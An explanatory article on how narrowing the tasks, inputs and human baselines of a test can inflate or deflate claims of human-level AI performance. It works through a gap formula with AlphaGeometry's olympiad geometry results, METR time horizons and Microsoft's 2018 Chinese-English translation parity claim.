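# How narrowing the task distribution inflates claims of human-level AI performance

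## What a claim of human-level performance says and leaves out

Developers, researchers and journalists often describe what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do by comparing it with people, saying that it "matches doctors" or "codes at human level". Such a comparison rests on a test in which the system and some group of people attempted a limited number of tasks under particular conditions. If the claim covers more work than the test did, it can be false even though every published number is correct. Conversely, a test built only from tasks that current systems fail makes them look weaker than they are.

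Researchers have compared AI with people since the field's early days, and *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) defends the practice. People know roughly what other people can do, so the comparison helps policymakers and the public judge which work AI might take over and what risks it brings. But it also produces contradictory headlines. Large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, have beaten humans on some academic tests and done worse than humans on more realistic tasks. The paper attributes part of the contradiction to the choice of tasks and the choice of humans.

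### One claim, written out

Take an invented example. A company announces: "Our AI translates as well as a professional." A fuller version might read:

> Our system translated 400 passages from English news articles into German. It received them as clean typed text and had no deadline and no contact with a client. Two bilingual editors gave its translations an average rating of 4.2 out of 5. Twelve freelance translators with at least three years' experience earned the same average on the same passages. We left out another 30 passages for which the system returned no translation.

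The long version of the claim specifies the tasks (English news into German), the inputs (clean typed text), the conditions (no deadline, no client), the people (twelve freelancers), the results that counted (all except the 30 blanks) and the score (an average of editors' ratings). If any of these changed, the tie might disappear. The long version may be true and rather impressive, but a hospital that needs discharge letters in Somali can learn almost nothing from it about how well the system would translate them.

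Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds similar gaps in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", which doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what access and effort the comparison allowed.

Published tests often omit such details too. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that work with images and text. Only 49 reports gave a human result. One stated a time limit for the people who took the test, and one gave the resolution of their screens. The benchmarks all came from one evaluation toolkit, so the counts may not hold for tests of coding or medicine.

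### The basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target distribution | The full range of tasks a claim is about, each weighted by how often it occurs or how much it matters | Everything professional translators take on in a year, from contracts to film subtitles |
| Tested distribution | The tasks that testers in fact gave to the AI and the humans | The 400 news passages |
| Coverage | The share of the target distribution that the test includes or that the system attempts | If news is a twentieth of translators' work, a test of news alone covers at most 5% |
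| Exclusion | Any task, input, run or answer that someone removes before computing the score | The 30 passages that came back blank |
| Human baseline | The measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks | The freelancers' average of 4.2 |
| Parity | No meaningful difference between the AI's score and the human baseline on a stated set of tasks | 4.2 against 4.2 on the 400 passages |
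| Benchmark | A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems | The 400 passages and the rating guide, once rivals can run them too |
| Time horizon | The length of task, in human working time, at which an AI succeeds half the time | A two-hour horizon: success on about half the jobs that take a translator two hours |

The target distribution is the term that announcements most easily leave vague. Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning a system about as broadly capable as a person, differ in which tasks they cover. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares three companies' wordings. OpenAI refers to "most economically valuable work" and Google to "most cognitive tasks", while Microsoft's AI chief describes a common view of AGI as matching people at all tasks. Writing a good letter to a friend is an unpaid cognitive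 task, so it counts under Google's wording but hardly at all under OpenAI's.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, puts the dependence into a formula. The generality of a system A is

G(A; μ, B) = E[Π(τ, A; B)], with τ drawn from μ.

Here μ is a distribution of tasks, τ is one task from it, Π is the system's performance on that task, and B is a budget of computing power, time and tools. E is the average. The score is undefined without μ, and changing how common each task is in μ can change the same system's score.

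A benchmark stands in for μ. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that benchmarks are valuable as proxies for real-world performance. A proxy can be close or distant. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider margins of error because the benchmark questions are only a sample. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the benchmark but not across the wider population. Even generalized accuracy covers only questions like those in the test. For the translation company, that means more English news, and the company cannot learn anything about contracts from a statistical analysis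 of news passages.

Human baselines vary just as much. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the AI. The human baseline for GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of PhD-level science questions, comes from specialists, who average about 70% according to Romero and colleagues. A system could match the general adult sample and still score well below the specialists, yet matching either group could be called "human-level".

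The time horizon measures an AI's ability by how long tasks take human experts. The nonprofit evaluator METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times human experts on each task, runs an AI on the same tasks, and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. In that first paper, leading models such as OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes. According to figures from The Information cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the horizon had reached about a human work week by November 2026 and was doubling every 3.6 months.

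### Once, at a given rate, or on the job

Headlines tend to merge three claims: that an AI did something once, that it succeeds at a given rate on a stated set of tasks, and that it can do the job.

A single case is enough to show that an AI did something once, provided that someone has checked the result and established that the system, rather than the people prompting it, did the work. Earlier failures do not count against that claim, but they matter to anyone who wants the system to succeed again. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who saw one success in that range could not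 tell whether the next attempt at the same task would succeed.

To report a success rate, testers have to state the set of tasks, the number of attempts and the outcome of each attempt. If the claim mentions humans, they also need a human baseline on the same tasks. METR makes six independent runs per task, and its reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating before they settle the scores. The results support a claim that a model completes software tasks of a certain length with a certain reliability.

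A claim about a job needs evidence from the job itself, including its usual mix of tasks, its vague instructions and its work with colleagues. METR says on its own page that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. The humans who set the task times had little context, like a new hire on the first day, and the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Most jobs also involve other people and kinds of success that no algorithm can score. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) adds that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, which a 50% horizon does not address.

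The November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), shows how much a success rate on tasks can differ from the ability to do a job. Its title refers only to capabilities that bear on AI research and development. Besides longer tasks, METR added some that call for judgment. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's headline mentions the weakness in judgment, but it opens by describing a success rate on selected tasks as "a week's worth of human work", which many readers will take as a statement about jobs.

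Fletcher and Khan report a similar step by Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, who has suggested that some current models may already be a kind of AGI. As support, she compared the coding ability of the company's model Claude with that of its top engineers. Fletcher and Khan treat matching humans in a single domain such as coding as evidence of specialised competence under well-defined conditions. That seems right, and it doesn't diminish Claude's coding ability.

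### How a test becomes narrower than the claim

Testers can restrict the inputs to only some of the material in the target distribution. The translation company used clean typed text and no scans or handwriting. Romero and colleagues similarly dropped questions that needed a picture when they assembled human exam questions for their own scales.

They can also choose the scenarios, meaning the situations and conditions in which the work takes place. METR's standard tasks are self-contained, with clear success criteria that a computer can check. Programmers ordinarily do plenty of work that isn't self-contained and has no such criteria.

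Someone can also remove failures after the test, as the company did with its 30 blanks. This does not always favour the AI. METR times its tasks using only successful human attempts, reasoning that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. When ErnestScribbler (2026) counted the failed human attempts as well, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the AI horizons rose by 28 to 47%. By that estimate, leaving out the failures had made the models look weaker than they were.

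None of this is misconduct. Every test restricts something, and Majumdar explains why no claim of generality can avoid doing so. The claim that a system can solve any problem is false if the class of problems has no limits, because no algorithm can solve some of them. If the speaker limits the class until success becomes possible, "the restriction itself carries all the substantive content". Readers therefore need to know a test's restrictions for the claim to mean anything. METR's page states its restrictions by listing the fields its tasks come from and the background of its human testers.

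A claim of human-level performance becomes misleading when it covers more than the test did. "Our system matches experienced freelancers on English news into German" is a fair summary of the invented test, apart from the blanks. The same data don't support "Our AI translates as well as a professional." How wrong that broader claim is can be calculated from the share of work the test left out and how well the system does on it. A scope statement, a few lines beside the score describing what the test covered, would let readers see the gap. Some evaluators could not write one. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) links exaggerated claims to evaluations whose designers never stated clearly what they were testing before they began.

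### Who chooses the tasks

Aguilera Briones argues that the party making the claim picks the task set. A company that writes no test of its own still decides which published scores go into the announcement. It decides after the system exists, and it can widen or narrow the set once the results are in.

Aguilera Briones applies the argument to a typical claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim can pass if the claimant's own selection of tasks counts as broad enough. A stricter reading of "well-educated adult" requires parity across ten areas of mental ability fixed in advance by psychological theory. The systems in a 2025 study failed on that reading, with serious deficits in areas including long-term memory. Because the wording of the claim does not specify which reading applies, Aguilera Briones gives the lowest mark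 for generality to any definition that a system can satisfy on tasks "selectable at the point of claim".

A claimant can reasonably argue that if a system produces expert-grade work across a wide range of paid tasks, demanding further proof of generality can look like quibbling, and that whoever demands it has also chosen a task set. Aguilera Briones accepts much of this, and adds that choosing one's own benchmark is no evidence that the score is false. The two sides should argue openly about which task set should decide the claim. The paper is conceptual and does not count how often claimants choose their own tests. Aguilera Briones also selected the definitions, scored them and wrote the example claim without a second rater. However, the point that a score is only as general as the chosen task set does not depend on that scoring.

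Later changes to a task set are not always suspect. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, it compared the trend under the old and new versions. The doubling time was 196 days under both when METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models, although it acknowledged that the trend was somewhat sensitive to which tasks the suite contained. METR also says it mostly builds tasks that models cannot yet do but may manage within a year or two, and it lists selection bias as one possible consequence.

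## Calculating how much a restriction changes the result

A single formula gives the difference between a score on a narrow test and the score on the broader set of tasks that a claim covers. It applies to scores that are averages over tasks, such as the share of problems solved, but not directly to measures like the time horizon.

### The gap formula

Let c be coverage, here the share of the target distribution that the test includes. Let A_S be the AI's average score on the tested tasks and A_E its average on the excluded ones, with H_S and H_E as the matching averages for people. The averages over the whole target distribution are then

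A = c·A_S + (1 − c)·A_E

H = c·H_S + (1 − c)·H_E

Write D for the AI's score minus the human score, so that a positive D means the AI is ahead. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

D = c·D_S + (1 − c)·D_E

An announcement usually reports D_S, and readers take it for D. Their error is

D_S − D = (1 − c)·(D_S − D_E)

A test can therefore omit most of the target distribution and still give an accurate result, provided the AI compares with people equally well on the omitted part. Drawing tasks at random achieves this, apart from chance variation. Omitting tasks can inflate the result when the reason for leaving them out also makes them hard for the AI. The same calculation applies whether the omitted part consists of exam problems, questions that a system declined to answer (selective prediction), or occupations that a work benchmark never sampled.

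### Bounds and the break-even score

Often nobody has run the AI on the excluded tasks, so D_E is unknown. It still has limits. If scores run from 0 to 1, D_E cannot be lower than −1 or higher than 1, which means that

c·D_S − (1 − c) ≤ D ≤ c·D_S + (1 − c)

In the translation example, English news made up 5% of translators' work. If scores run from 0 to 100, a tie on news means the gap across all their work could be anywhere from −95 to +95 points. If the test had covered 95% of the work, a tie would have put that gap within 5 points of zero.

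The range narrows when the human score on the excluded tasks is available, as it often is for exams. The AI's own score there must still lie between 0 and 1, so

c·D_S − (1 − c)·H_E ≤ D ≤ c·D_S + (1 − c)·(1 − H_E)

It is also possible to work out what the AI would have to score on the excluded tasks for parity overall. Setting D to zero and solving for A_E gives the break-even score:

A_E* = H_E − c·D_S / (1 − c)

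To match people on the full set of tasks, an AI that tied with them on the tested tasks must also tie with them on the rest. One that led can fall behind on the rest by some amount, and one that trailed must lead by enough to make up the difference. If the break-even score is above 1, the AI cannot match people overall. Otherwise, the reader can judge whether the system would plausibly reach that score on the tasks its developers left out.

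### AlphaGeometry on 30 problems and on 50

AlphaGeometry, a program from Google DeepMind, proves theorems in plane geometry. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, tested it on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. The program needs each problem written in a specialised geometry language rather than ordinary English, and that language could express only some of the IMO's geometry problems since 2000. The test set consisted of 30 problems that the language could express. Later work supplied the scores on the problems that this first test excluded.

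AlphaGeometry solved 25 of the problems. The researchers estimated that the average gold medallist would have scored 25.9, after rescaling contest marks so that 4 out of 7 counted as 0.57 of a problem. Programs scored either 1 or 0 for each problem. The researchers called the comparison approximate, partly because contestants work from problems written in ordinary language.

The researchers were careful to limit their claim to this set, on which they said the program was "approaching the performance of an average International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gold medallist". They also said they had excluded geometric inequalities and combinatorial geometry. Scientific American's headline, *AI Does Math as Well as Math Olympians*, was broader, and only the article's text mentioned the 25 geometry problems.

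*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) later used every IMO geometry problem from 2000 to 2024, which made 50 problems in its format. Its results table shows that the original AlphaGeometry solved 27 of the 50, or 54%, and the average gold medallist solved 40.9. For the original 30 problems, the table repeats the scores of 25 for AlphaGeometry and 25.9 for the average gold medallist. Subtracting these from the scores on all 50 gives the scores on the 20 problems that the first test excluded.

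| Problems | AlphaGeometry | Average gold medallist | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 30 | 25 (83.3%) | 25.9 (86.3%) | −3.0 |
| The other 20 | 2 (10.0%) | 15.0 (75.0%) | −65.0 |
| All 50 | 27 (54.0%) | 40.9 (81.8%) | −27.8 |

Coverage is 30/50, or 0.6, and the formula recombines the parts:

D = 0.6 × (−3.0) + 0.4 × (−65.0) = −1.8 − 26.0 = −27.8 points

Nearly all of the gap comes from the excluded problems. The medallists also did worse on them, but only by about 11 points, while AlphaGeometry's score fell by 73.

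The 30 results and the medallists' marks were enough to show that the gap on all 50 problems lay between −31.8 and +8.2 points. The break-even score on the other 20 problems was 0.75 + (0.6 × 0.03)/0.4 = 0.795, so AlphaGeometry needed to solve 15.9 of them for parity. That was unlikely, because it could not express most of them. It solved 27 problems in total, just under the average bronze medallist's 27.1.

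For AlphaGeometry, c is 60%, because the original test contained 30 of the 50 problems in the larger set. Two other published figures measure how many problems its language could express. Trinh and colleagues reported that the language could represent 75% of the IMO geometry problems, leaving out combinatorial ones, while Chervonyi and colleagues put its coverage of the larger set at 66%, or 33 of 50. The language could therefore express three problems that were not in the original test, and these must include the two further problems that AlphaGeometry solved. Using 0.66 in the formula with the gaps in the table would give −24.1 points, which is almost 4 points from the true figure.

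The subtraction is valid only if the 50 problems include the original 30 unchanged, as Chervonyi and colleagues describe. Partial credit also slightly favours the medallists, since a program got no credit for half a proof. Neither point could plausibly explain a gap of 13 problems on a set of 20.

The target distribution for the magazine's headline is wider still. The IMO sets six problems a year, or 150 between 2000 and 2024. Chervonyi and colleagues count 45 of those as geometry (they split some in two to reach 50). AlphaGeometry could not attempt any of the other 105, which cover algebra, number theory and combinatorics. For every 10 percentage points that medallists average on those 105 problems, the gap on the whole contest widens by 7.

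### Random points and the same 30 problems

Olympiad geometry proofs often depend on auxiliary points, which the problem doesn't mention and the solver has to add to the diagram. In AlphaGeometry, a language model proposes these points and a rule-based engine works out what follows from them. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) added points at random instead of using a language model, ran the engine and tried again if it found no proof. This method solved 25 of the same 30 problems.

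Their own method, HAGeo, also uses no neural network, but it adds points in promising places, such as where several lines and circles meet. It solved 28 problems. Their engine solved 15 without any added points.

A score close to a gold medallist's on these 30 problems therefore doesn't require a model trained to choose where to add points. The comparison doesn't show whether AlphaGeometry's language model is better than chance, because the random version also used a newer engine, roughly 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and able to handle one point under two names, and could make thousands of attempts per problem. When Trinh and colleagues kept their own engine fixed, adding the language model raised the number of problems solved from 14 to 25.

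Duan and colleagues also found an error in AlphaGeometry's published proof of a 2020 problem. One step assumes without proof that three points lie on a line, so they credit the program with 24 problems instead of 25. If that correction carries over to the full set, AlphaGeometry solved 26 of the 50 and the gap grows to 29.8 points.

### How later systems closed the gap

The first claim to have beaten gold medallists came within months of AlphaGeometry, in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024). Wu's method, a technique from the 1970s, turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations. Trinh and colleagues had reported that it solved 10 of the 30 problems. Sinha and colleagues solved 15 with it on a laptop, although their software could not express four of the 30. AlphaGeometry had missed two of those 15, so the two methods together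 solved 27, compared with the gold medallists' average of 25.9. Sinha and colleagues called the combination "the first AI method which outperforms an IMO gold medalist".

Chervonyi and colleagues object in a footnote that this result used a subset of the IMO problems, and their table has no score for the combination on all 50. AlphaGeometry alone had solved two of the other 20 problems, so the combination would have solved between 29 and 47 of the 50. That puts it between 23.8 percentage points below the gold medallists and 12.2 points above them. The claim may be true of olympiad geometry as a whole, but the published result cannot establish it.

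AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of the 50 problems and was the first of these systems to pass the medallists on the full set. Chervonyi and colleagues extended the geometry language to moving points and to linear equations between angles or distances, which raised its coverage from 66% to 88%. They also built a faster engine, a larger language model and a search that shares discoveries between parallel attempts. Of the 15 additional problems that the new version solved, five were in the original 30 and ten in the other 20.

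InternGeometry followed in December 2025. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a language model that proposes a step, has a geometry engine check it and uses the result to plan the next, for up to 200 steps. It solved 44 of the 50 problems, including every one that AlphaGeometry2 had solved. A problem counted as solved if any of 256 attempts succeeded.

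| System | Solved of the original 30 | Needed of the other 20 to match gold medallists | Solved of the other 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | 25 | 15.9 | 2 |
| AlphaGeometry with Wu's method | 27 | 13.9 | No published result |
| HAGeo | 28 | 12.9 | No published result |
| AlphaGeometry2 | 30 | 10.9 | 12 |
| InternGeometry | 30 | 10.9 | 14 |

The average gold medallist scored 15.0 on the 20 problems in the last column, so AlphaGeometry2 and InternGeometry both still trail there. They are ahead overall because they lead by 4.1 problems on the original 30. Most of the unsolved problems cover material that the first test left out. Six of AlphaGeometry2's eight failures were problems that its language could not express, such as inequalities and problems with a variable number of points, and InternGeometry failed on the same six.

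By 2026, the state of the art had moved to systems that take the whole exam. The system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), built on the Nemotron language models, officially entered that year's IMO. The contest's graders gave it 30 marks out of 42, one above the gold-medal cutoff, with full marks on the geometry problem. For a claim about that exam, c is 1, so the reported result needs no correction.

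Work on geometry alone has turned to proofs that a computer can check in Lean, a general-purpose proof language. *MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports such proofs for 43 past IMO geometry problems and the one from 2026. For 29 of the 43, the program also produced a correct formal version of the problem on its own. In the other 14 cases, its version was false as written. The program proved this with a counterexample, and experts then corrected the wording. The right number to quote is 29 if the claim covers translating the problem as well as proving it, and 43 if it covers only the proof.

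### Reweighting the same tasks

A test can include every type of task and still not settle whether the AI matches humans, because the result also depends on how much weight the target distribution gives each type. Suppose the translation company runs a new test with 80 news articles and 20 contracts. Editors accept 90% of the AI's news translations and 85% of the freelancers'. For contracts, they accept 60% of the AI's translations and 75% of the freelancers'.

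| Weighting | AI | Freelancers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As tested (80% news, 20% contracts) | 84.0% | 83.0% | +1.0 |
| Each contract counts three times, because errors cost more | 77.1% | 80.7% | −3.6 |
| A client with equal amounts of each | 75.0% | 80.0% | −5.0 |

Every row uses the same translations and the same editors' decisions. The AI leads by 5 points on news and trails by 15 on contracts, so it leads overall only when contracts make up less than a quarter of the weight. A company that knows its clients' mix of work can calculate whether the AI would lead on that mix, but only if it has the two separate scores.

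AlphaGeometry2's win over the gold medallists is almost as sensitive. It leads by 13.7 points on the original 30 problems and trails by 15 on the others, which make up 40% of the set. If those other problems made up more than about 48% of the set, the medallists would be ahead. InternGeometry would keep its lead until they made up 73%.

Five of the 45 IMO problems appear as two entries each in the set of 50, so they count double. Zhao and colleagues' problem-by-problem results show that AlphaGeometry2 solved both halves of all five. If each counted once, it would have solved 37 of 45, or 82% instead of 84%. The medallists' average would also change, so this doesn't settle whether AlphaGeometry2 would keep its 1.1-problem lead.

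Changing the mix of tasks can reverse the ranking of two systems only if each system leads on some of the tasks. Duan and colleagues compared HAGeo with AlphaGeometry on 409 olympiad problems, grouped into five difficulty bands using ratings from users of a mathematics platform. With roughly equal numbers of attempts, HAGeo solved 64.3% and AlphaGeometry, on a reduced search budget, solved 43.3%. Giving each band equal weight lowers those scores to about 44% and 27%, because the hard bands contain few problems. HAGeo led in every band, so no weighting of the bands could put AlphaGeometry ahead.

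The benefit of AlphaGeometry's language model also depends on the mix of problems. Sicca, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Newclid*, point out that AlphaGeometry beat the best purely rule-based version by about 23 percentage points on the original 30 problems. On a second set of 231 problems, which Trinh and colleagues had also used, it led by 6.5 points, 98.7% to 92.2%. Sicca and colleagues call the larger set more representative, while Duan and colleagues call its problems relatively simple. Both descriptions could be accurate, because the set includes textbook exercises and famous theorems, so it may represent plane geometry in general fairly well but the IMO rather badly.

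### The sampling error of 30 problems

If the claim extends to similar problems outside the set of 30, such as those in future contests, the success rate also has sampling error. Duan and colleagues warn that such a small benchmark can give unstable results. The standard error of a success rate p on n independent problems is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 25 out of 30, this is 6.8 percentage points, or about two problems. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with Wilson's method because it suits small samples, runs from 66% to 93%.

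AlphaGeometry's deficit of 0.9 problems and the lead of 1.1 problems that Sinha and colleagues reported were both well within that error. Calculating an exact standard error for the gap would require the medallists' marks on each problem, since people and programs may find the same problems hard. As a rough guide, though, a difference of about one problem on this set cannot show whether the program or the medallists are better at problems of that kind.

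The interval accounts only for random variation in which problems are drawn from a set of similar ones. AlphaGeometry solved 54% of the full set of 50 problems, well below the interval's lower bound.

The set of 50 includes every IMO geometry problem from 2000 to 2024, so this kind of sampling error applies only when the scores are used to predict results in future contests. AlphaGeometry2 outscored the average gold medallist by 1.1 problems, with a standard error of about 2.6, and InternGeometry did so by 3.1, with a standard error of about 2.3. Neither lead is large enough to be confident of the same result on new problems.

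## Checking which inputs were admitted to the test

Trinh and colleagues wrote down which geometry problems AlphaGeometry could not attempt. Many reports give no such list, and readers then have to find the missing inputs themselves before they can estimate how much the omission changed the result. The check has three steps:

1. List the types of input that the claim's words imply. Use the wording of the announcement or headline, since that is what most people will repeat.
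2. List the types that were in the test, going by the description of the data. Look at where the material came from as well as what its label is.
3. For each type on the first list but not the second, ask whether it is harder for the AI than for people.

Under the gap formula, leaving out blurry scans favours neither the AI nor the freelancers if such scans lower both ratings equally, which is why the third step is needed.

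Separate scores for the AI and for people on each type of input would show whether the choice of inputs inflated the result. Without them, a reader can still consider how the system works to judge which inputs it might handle worse than people. For example, a translation program that receives one sentence at a time cannot use anything in the previous paragraph, while a human translator can.

### Microsoft's claim of parity in 2018

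Microsoft (2018) announced in March that its researchers believed they had built the first system able to translate sentences from Chinese news articles into English as well as a person. This wording implies news written in Chinese. A post on the company's translation blog, *Neural Machine Translation reaches historic milestone* (2018), opened more broadly with a system that could "translate with the same accuracy as a human from Chinese to English", and mentioned news only when describing the test. The broader claim also covers contracts, novels and text messages.

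*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) was the research behind both announcements. The test set, newstest2017, contained 2,001 sentences of news from the 2017 competition of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Bilingual crowd workers saw a Chinese sentence with one English translation and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the English conveyed its meaning. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0, new translations from a professional vendor averaged 68.5, and Google's public translator averaged 54.1. The researchers reported parity because they had defined it as having no statistically significant difference between the human and machine scores.

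Microsoft's researchers took more care than most. They included deliberately damaged translations and dropped workers who failed to notice them, collected three workers' scores for each task, and ran the evaluation on four random subsets of the test set. They also wrote that the result did not necessarily extend to other languages or subjects. But random subsets of a test set share the flaws of the whole set. Microsoft released its data, and within months two groups of researchers had used it to find two restrictions that the announcements did not mention.

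### Chinese text that began as English

WMT built its test set to evaluate translation both from Chinese to English and from English to Chinese. The organisers took about 1,000 sentences of Chinese news and about 1,000 of English news, and had each half translated into the other language. Half of the Chinese input had therefore been translated from English, and Microsoft's system translated it back.

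Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, suspected that this half was easier for a machine because translated text tends to be simpler than original writing. Consistent with this, the text originally written in Chinese had a 13% higher ratio of different words to total words in samples of equal length.

Toral and colleagues then asked five people to rank three English versions of each sentence: the vendor's translation, the output of Microsoft's system and that of Google Translate. Two were professional translators, and three were language-technology researchers who were native Chinese speakers. The evaluators worked through 49 news documents, 503 sentences in all, in their original order and with the neighbouring Chinese sentences in view. Toral and colleagues converted the 6,675 pairwise judgements into scores, where higher is better, using TrueSkill, a method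 for rating players from the results of their games.

| Original language of the text | Human translation | Microsoft's system | Google Translate | Is the gap between human and Microsoft significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.939 | 1.199 | −3.144 | Yes |
| English | 0.772 | 1.059 | −1.832 | No |
| Both | 1.587 | 1.231 | −2.819 | Yes |

These raters preferred the human translations even on the two halves together, so the new procedure had changed more than the choice of text. To isolate the effect of the original language, Toral and colleagues went back to the ratings that Microsoft had collected from its own crowd workers. The system scored more than 6 points higher, out of 100, on text originally written in English than on text originally written in Chinese, while the human translations scored only very slightly higher. On the Chinese originals, the kind of text that Microsoft's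 announcement described, the human translations led the system by about 5 points. That lead was borderline in a statistical model of all the ratings (p = 0.06) and significant in a model of the Chinese originals alone (p < 0.05).

The human translations in the English half were also often poor. One begins "Take a look of the astounding architecture". Toral and colleagues speculate that an inexperienced translator wrote them, or that someone lightly corrected a machine's output. The machine's better result in the second row of the table may therefore be partly due to poor human translations as well as easy text. Neither explanation supports the claim, which was about translating Chinese news.

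### Sentences without their articles

Microsoft's raters saw sentences in random order, but people read news as whole articles. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested whether this mattered. They used only articles originally written in Chinese, which removed the first restriction, and recruited professional translators with an average of 13.7 years' experience.

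The translators compared the vendor's translation with one from Microsoft's best system without knowing which was which. They judged some of the material as single sentences and some as whole articles, never the same text in both forms. Four translators saw the Chinese and chose the more accurate translation, while another four saw only the English and chose the better written one.

| What the translators judged | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
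|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

The first row roughly reproduces Microsoft's tie. The machine's small lead there was not significant (p = 0.244), although the raters were experts and the text was native Chinese. The human translations scored significantly higher in the other three rows.

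An article about a phone app shows why context mattered. The human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while Microsoft's system called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" within six sentences. A rater who sees only one of those sentences has little reason to object to the name. The system translated each sentence separately, so it could not keep the name consistent. The answer to the check's third question is therefore that whole articles were harder for this AI than for people.

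Läubli and colleagues point out that they did not replicate Microsoft's experiment, since they also changed the raters and the scoring method, and that their result does not imply that Microsoft made an error. Professional translators judging whole articles still found the machine's translation more accurate in over a third of cases, which few people would have predicted a couple of years earlier.

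### The 2020 recommendations

Members of both groups then combined their work in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), which added a count of errors in 150 sentences. One of them marked the errors without knowing the source of each translation. At least one error appeared in 118 of the machine's sentences and 81 of the vendor's. The machine got the word order wrong in 17 sentences and the vendor in one. The machine mistranslated names in 30 sentences and the vendor in 16.

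Two of their five recommendations concern the inputs:

- Use text originally written in the language from which the system translates.
- Evaluate whole documents instead of isolated sentences.

The other three recommendations are that professional translators should do the rating, that they should judge fluency as well as accuracy, and that nobody should heavily edit the human translations for fluency before the comparison. The last is based on a second set of human translations, which the researchers had ordered from another vendor and an editor had polished. This set left out part of the meaning in 62 of the 150 sentences, compared with 34 for the machine and 22 for the first vendor. When raters compared the machine with the polished set, they no longer found the machine significantly less accurate.

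WMT adopted both recommendations about inputs in 2019, and this changed the result for English to Czech. A system that had outscored the human translation in 2018 did significantly worse than the human in 2019. Läubli and colleagues report that the human lead on WMT's standardised scale was also larger when raters judged whole documents. These results support findings that otherwise rested on a handful of raters, one kind of text and one pair of languages.

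### Machine translation against professionals in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, human translators no longer always won, even on the stricter tests. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports an evaluation that used original source text and whole documents or long extracts. For most languages, annotators marked each error and then scored the passage from 0 to 100. Translations by professional agencies were in the top group for six of the 15 language pairs that had them, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro equalled or beat them in ten. The year before, human translations were in the top group for seven of 11 pairs (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*), but the languages and texts changed between the two years.

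The scores varied greatly from one language to another:

| Translation from English into | Agency translators | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) |
| Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 (Algharb, a competition entry) |
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
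| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

Gemini equalled or beat the human translators in ten language pairs, but that count includes Maasai, even though Kocmi and colleagues call the quality of translation into Maasai largely unusable. They also caution that agency translations are not checked as thoroughly as a published book or a sworn legal translation, and that annotators' tastes may have affected the scores. A professional working under stricter conditions might well have scored higher than 70.5 in Russian.

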